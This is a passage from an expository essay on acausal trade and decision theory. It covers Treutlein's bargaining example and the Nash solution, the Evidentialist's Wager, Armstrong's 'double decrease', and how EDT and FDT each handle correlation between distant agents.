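In a prisoner's dilemma there is only one way to cooperate, but a trade can have many terms. Treutlein illustrates this with a case he derives from Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either spends on Alice's goals gives her 1 unit of utility. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns, so x units from one person give him √(2x) units of utility.

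If Alice and Bob each spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. Both do better because the first units Alice spends on Bob's goals help him far more than the last units he would have spent on them himself. They would also both gain if each spent 1.5 or 2.3 units on Bob's goals, but they can't discuss which amount to choose.

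The Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer in bargaining theory, maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. Here each would spend about 1.85 units on Bob, leaving Alice with 11.3 and Bob with 3.84. Treutlein suggests that distant agents might settle on this solution because it follows from a few plausible axioms that any of them could discover. It would then be a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to find it equally obvious.

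There are several difficulties, which Treutlein sets out himself:

- **The starting point.** The gains depend on what would happen without a deal. That could be selfish behavior by everyone, or it could be the outcome of threats that the parties would make to improve their position. If it is threats, the "compromise" can leave someone worse off than if nobody had traded.
- **Smaller groups.** Some of the agents may do better by making a deal among themselves. If the agents outside such a group respond by acting selfishly, there are cases in which no overall compromise is stable.
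- **Too many equilibria.** Treutlein generalizes Spohn's dependency equilibria to this setting and proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as the selfish one can be an equilibrium. The concept therefore permits cooperation without saying on what terms.

It is also doubtful whether the Nash solution would seem as obvious to agents who formalize fairness differently. Treutlein reviews a rival solution with its own axioms, and human economists haven't agreed on a single solution.

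### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who thinks CDT is probably right should still usually do what EDT recommends. Most decision theorists reject EDT, but if this argument is right, the altruists among them may not be able to ignore distant agents.

Their main example is a Newcomb problem with medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that the agent would take only B, and is empty otherwise. Each dose saves a life. Under EDT, taking only B is worth 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both is better by one life.

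Suppose the agent gives EDT a probability of 1% and weighs each theory's stakes by its probability. EDT then contributes 0.088 lives in favor of taking one box, and CDT contributes 0.99 lives in favor of taking both. She should take both boxes unless something makes EDT's stakes at least 11.25 times as large.

Other people who face similar choices could do that. If her taking one box is evidence that they take one box too, EDT counts the lives they would save, while CDT ignores those lives because her choice doesn't affect what they do. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 such people are enough even if her choice raises each person's probability of taking one box by only one percentage point. They cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

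The argument applies only to an altruist, because someone who wants only her own cure doesn't value strangers' cures. It also requires that the correlated agents do things she values. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who faces the same kind of problem with half the money and gives his winnings to an "anti-charity" that undoes a charity's work. Because his choice matches hers, including him halves EDT's stakes, from $9,600 to $4,800, and leaves CDT's at $10,000. They think such cases are rare, because anyone correlated with one agent is probably correlated with many others.

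The premise about weighing the theories is more doubtful. MacAskill and colleagues support it by noting that people's judgments change with the stakes. When box A contains only a stick of gum and box B may contain a million doses, taking only box B seems obviously right, even to many who would normally take both. But someone unsure which decision theory is correct should also be unsure how to weigh them, and then unsure how to settle that, and so on with no clear end. They call this a major challenge and leave open whether one ought to hedge at all.

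In an infinite universe the wager may become too strong. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that every way of comparing infinite worlds has serious problems. But on one leading approach, which compares larger and larger regions around the agent, EDT's stakes grow without limit while CDT's stay the same. Any probability for EDT above zero would then decide the choice in EDT's favor. A causal decision theorist could reasonably take this as a sign that the method of weighing the theories is wrong, since it would let a theory she considers almost certainly false determine much of what she does.

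### How much the agents must share

All these arguments require the choices of distant agents to be correlated with ours. Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory (FDT), thinks this takes less similarity than people suppose. Cooperation in a single dilemma requires two agents to share a decision algorithm, which is much less than sharing a whole mind. Two people who recognize that they are in the same simple game can do the same short calculation and reach the same answer, even if they would draw different pictures when asked to make a child laugh. On his view, an alien with the body of a squid could share the algorithm we use in such a dilemma.

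That seems right for a game with two buttons and known payoffs. A trade between strangers is more like the drawing, because each has to estimate which agents exist, what they want and what division they would accept, and the answers depend on everything that makes the two minds different. Armstrong began his 2017 series on acausal trade expecting subtle theoretical problems and concluded that most of the problems were practical.

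Some obstacles to acausal trade concern the agents themselves. Their values may conflict directly, as when one wants more green objects and the other wants fewer. They may have incompatible ideas of a fair deal, or their designers may have built them never to trade. Distant partners can respond only to the kinds of agent they expect to exist, so they offer an unusual agent little, and it loses little by giving them nothing.

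Such obstacles also compound each other, in what Armstrong calls a double decrease. Suppose that each of two agents loses x²/2 in utility by raising the other's utility by x. If both are certain to exist, each raises the other's utility by 1, loses 1/2 by doing so, and gains 1/2 overall. If each thinks that the other exists with probability e, it is worth raising the other's utility by only e. Each then loses e²/2, expects e × e in return, and gains e²/2 overall. Halving the probability therefore cuts the gain to a quarter, because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does. Treutlein finds that gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do for an agent whose utility is the logarithm of the resources spent on it.

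Armstrong allows that there could be so many possible partners that plenty of trade happens anyway. But we can only imagine these agents, with a lot of guesswork, so having more possible partners also gives us more chances to imagine ones that suit us. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of evidential cooperation, the subject isn't currently one of the organization's research priorities.

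### Which theory supplies which step

Once an agent has values for e, w and g, she can use EDT to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. This takes only ordinary conditional probability, and she doesn't have to suppose anything she knows to be false. She does have to be careful about where g comes from. If humans and aliens have both evolved generous feelings, the tickle defence applies, and only a correlation between the decisions themselves should count.

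FDT excludes the shared feeling from the start but has more trouble with the rest. It requires both agents to compute the same function. Kollin doubted that even two programs approximating one theory would do so, and agents with separate origins are less likely to. If Soares is right that they share some small algorithm, FDT recommends giving, and so does EDT. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the wager also works for both theories, because both take into account correlations that aren't causal. None of these steps seems to require FDT in particular, except for an agent who is already certain what she will do and so can't condition on the alternative.

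LessWrong's *Acausal trade* nevertheless describes such trade as a special case of updateless decision theory. That is too strong for the exchange of 1 unit for 3, because neither agent ignores anything it has learned. The description fits a more ambitious deal that Armstrong calls pre-existence trade, in which agents keep to whatever agreement they would have made before knowing whether they would exist. In *Acausal trade*, he pictures disembodied souls negotiating before the universe begins. If two of them are equally likely to exist, each agrees to raise the other's utility by the full 1 unit, however small that likelihood is, so there is no double decrease.

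An agent who exists may wonder why she should give anything up for a deal with someone who probably doesn't. The selfish guard who could enrich an inmate faced a similar question, but the guard and the inmate had once been one agent with one set of beliefs. *Anthropic decision theory* illustrates the difference with imaginary brands that compel their bearers to cooperate with one another. A common ancestor would want all its descendants to take every brand. Agents with no common ancestor have no earlier self whose wishes they could honor, so they would have to invent one.

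EDT takes g as an input and FDT takes a diagram, so neither theory provides the correlation itself. Treutlein argues that an agent dealing with a stranger can't first work out her beliefs about the correlation and then choose, because her partner's choice depends on its attempt to predict hers. If she commits to responding to her partner in a certain way, that may change the probabilities she was trying to estimate. He thinks humans might manage the evidential kind of cooperation despite this, but that trade through detailed mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.
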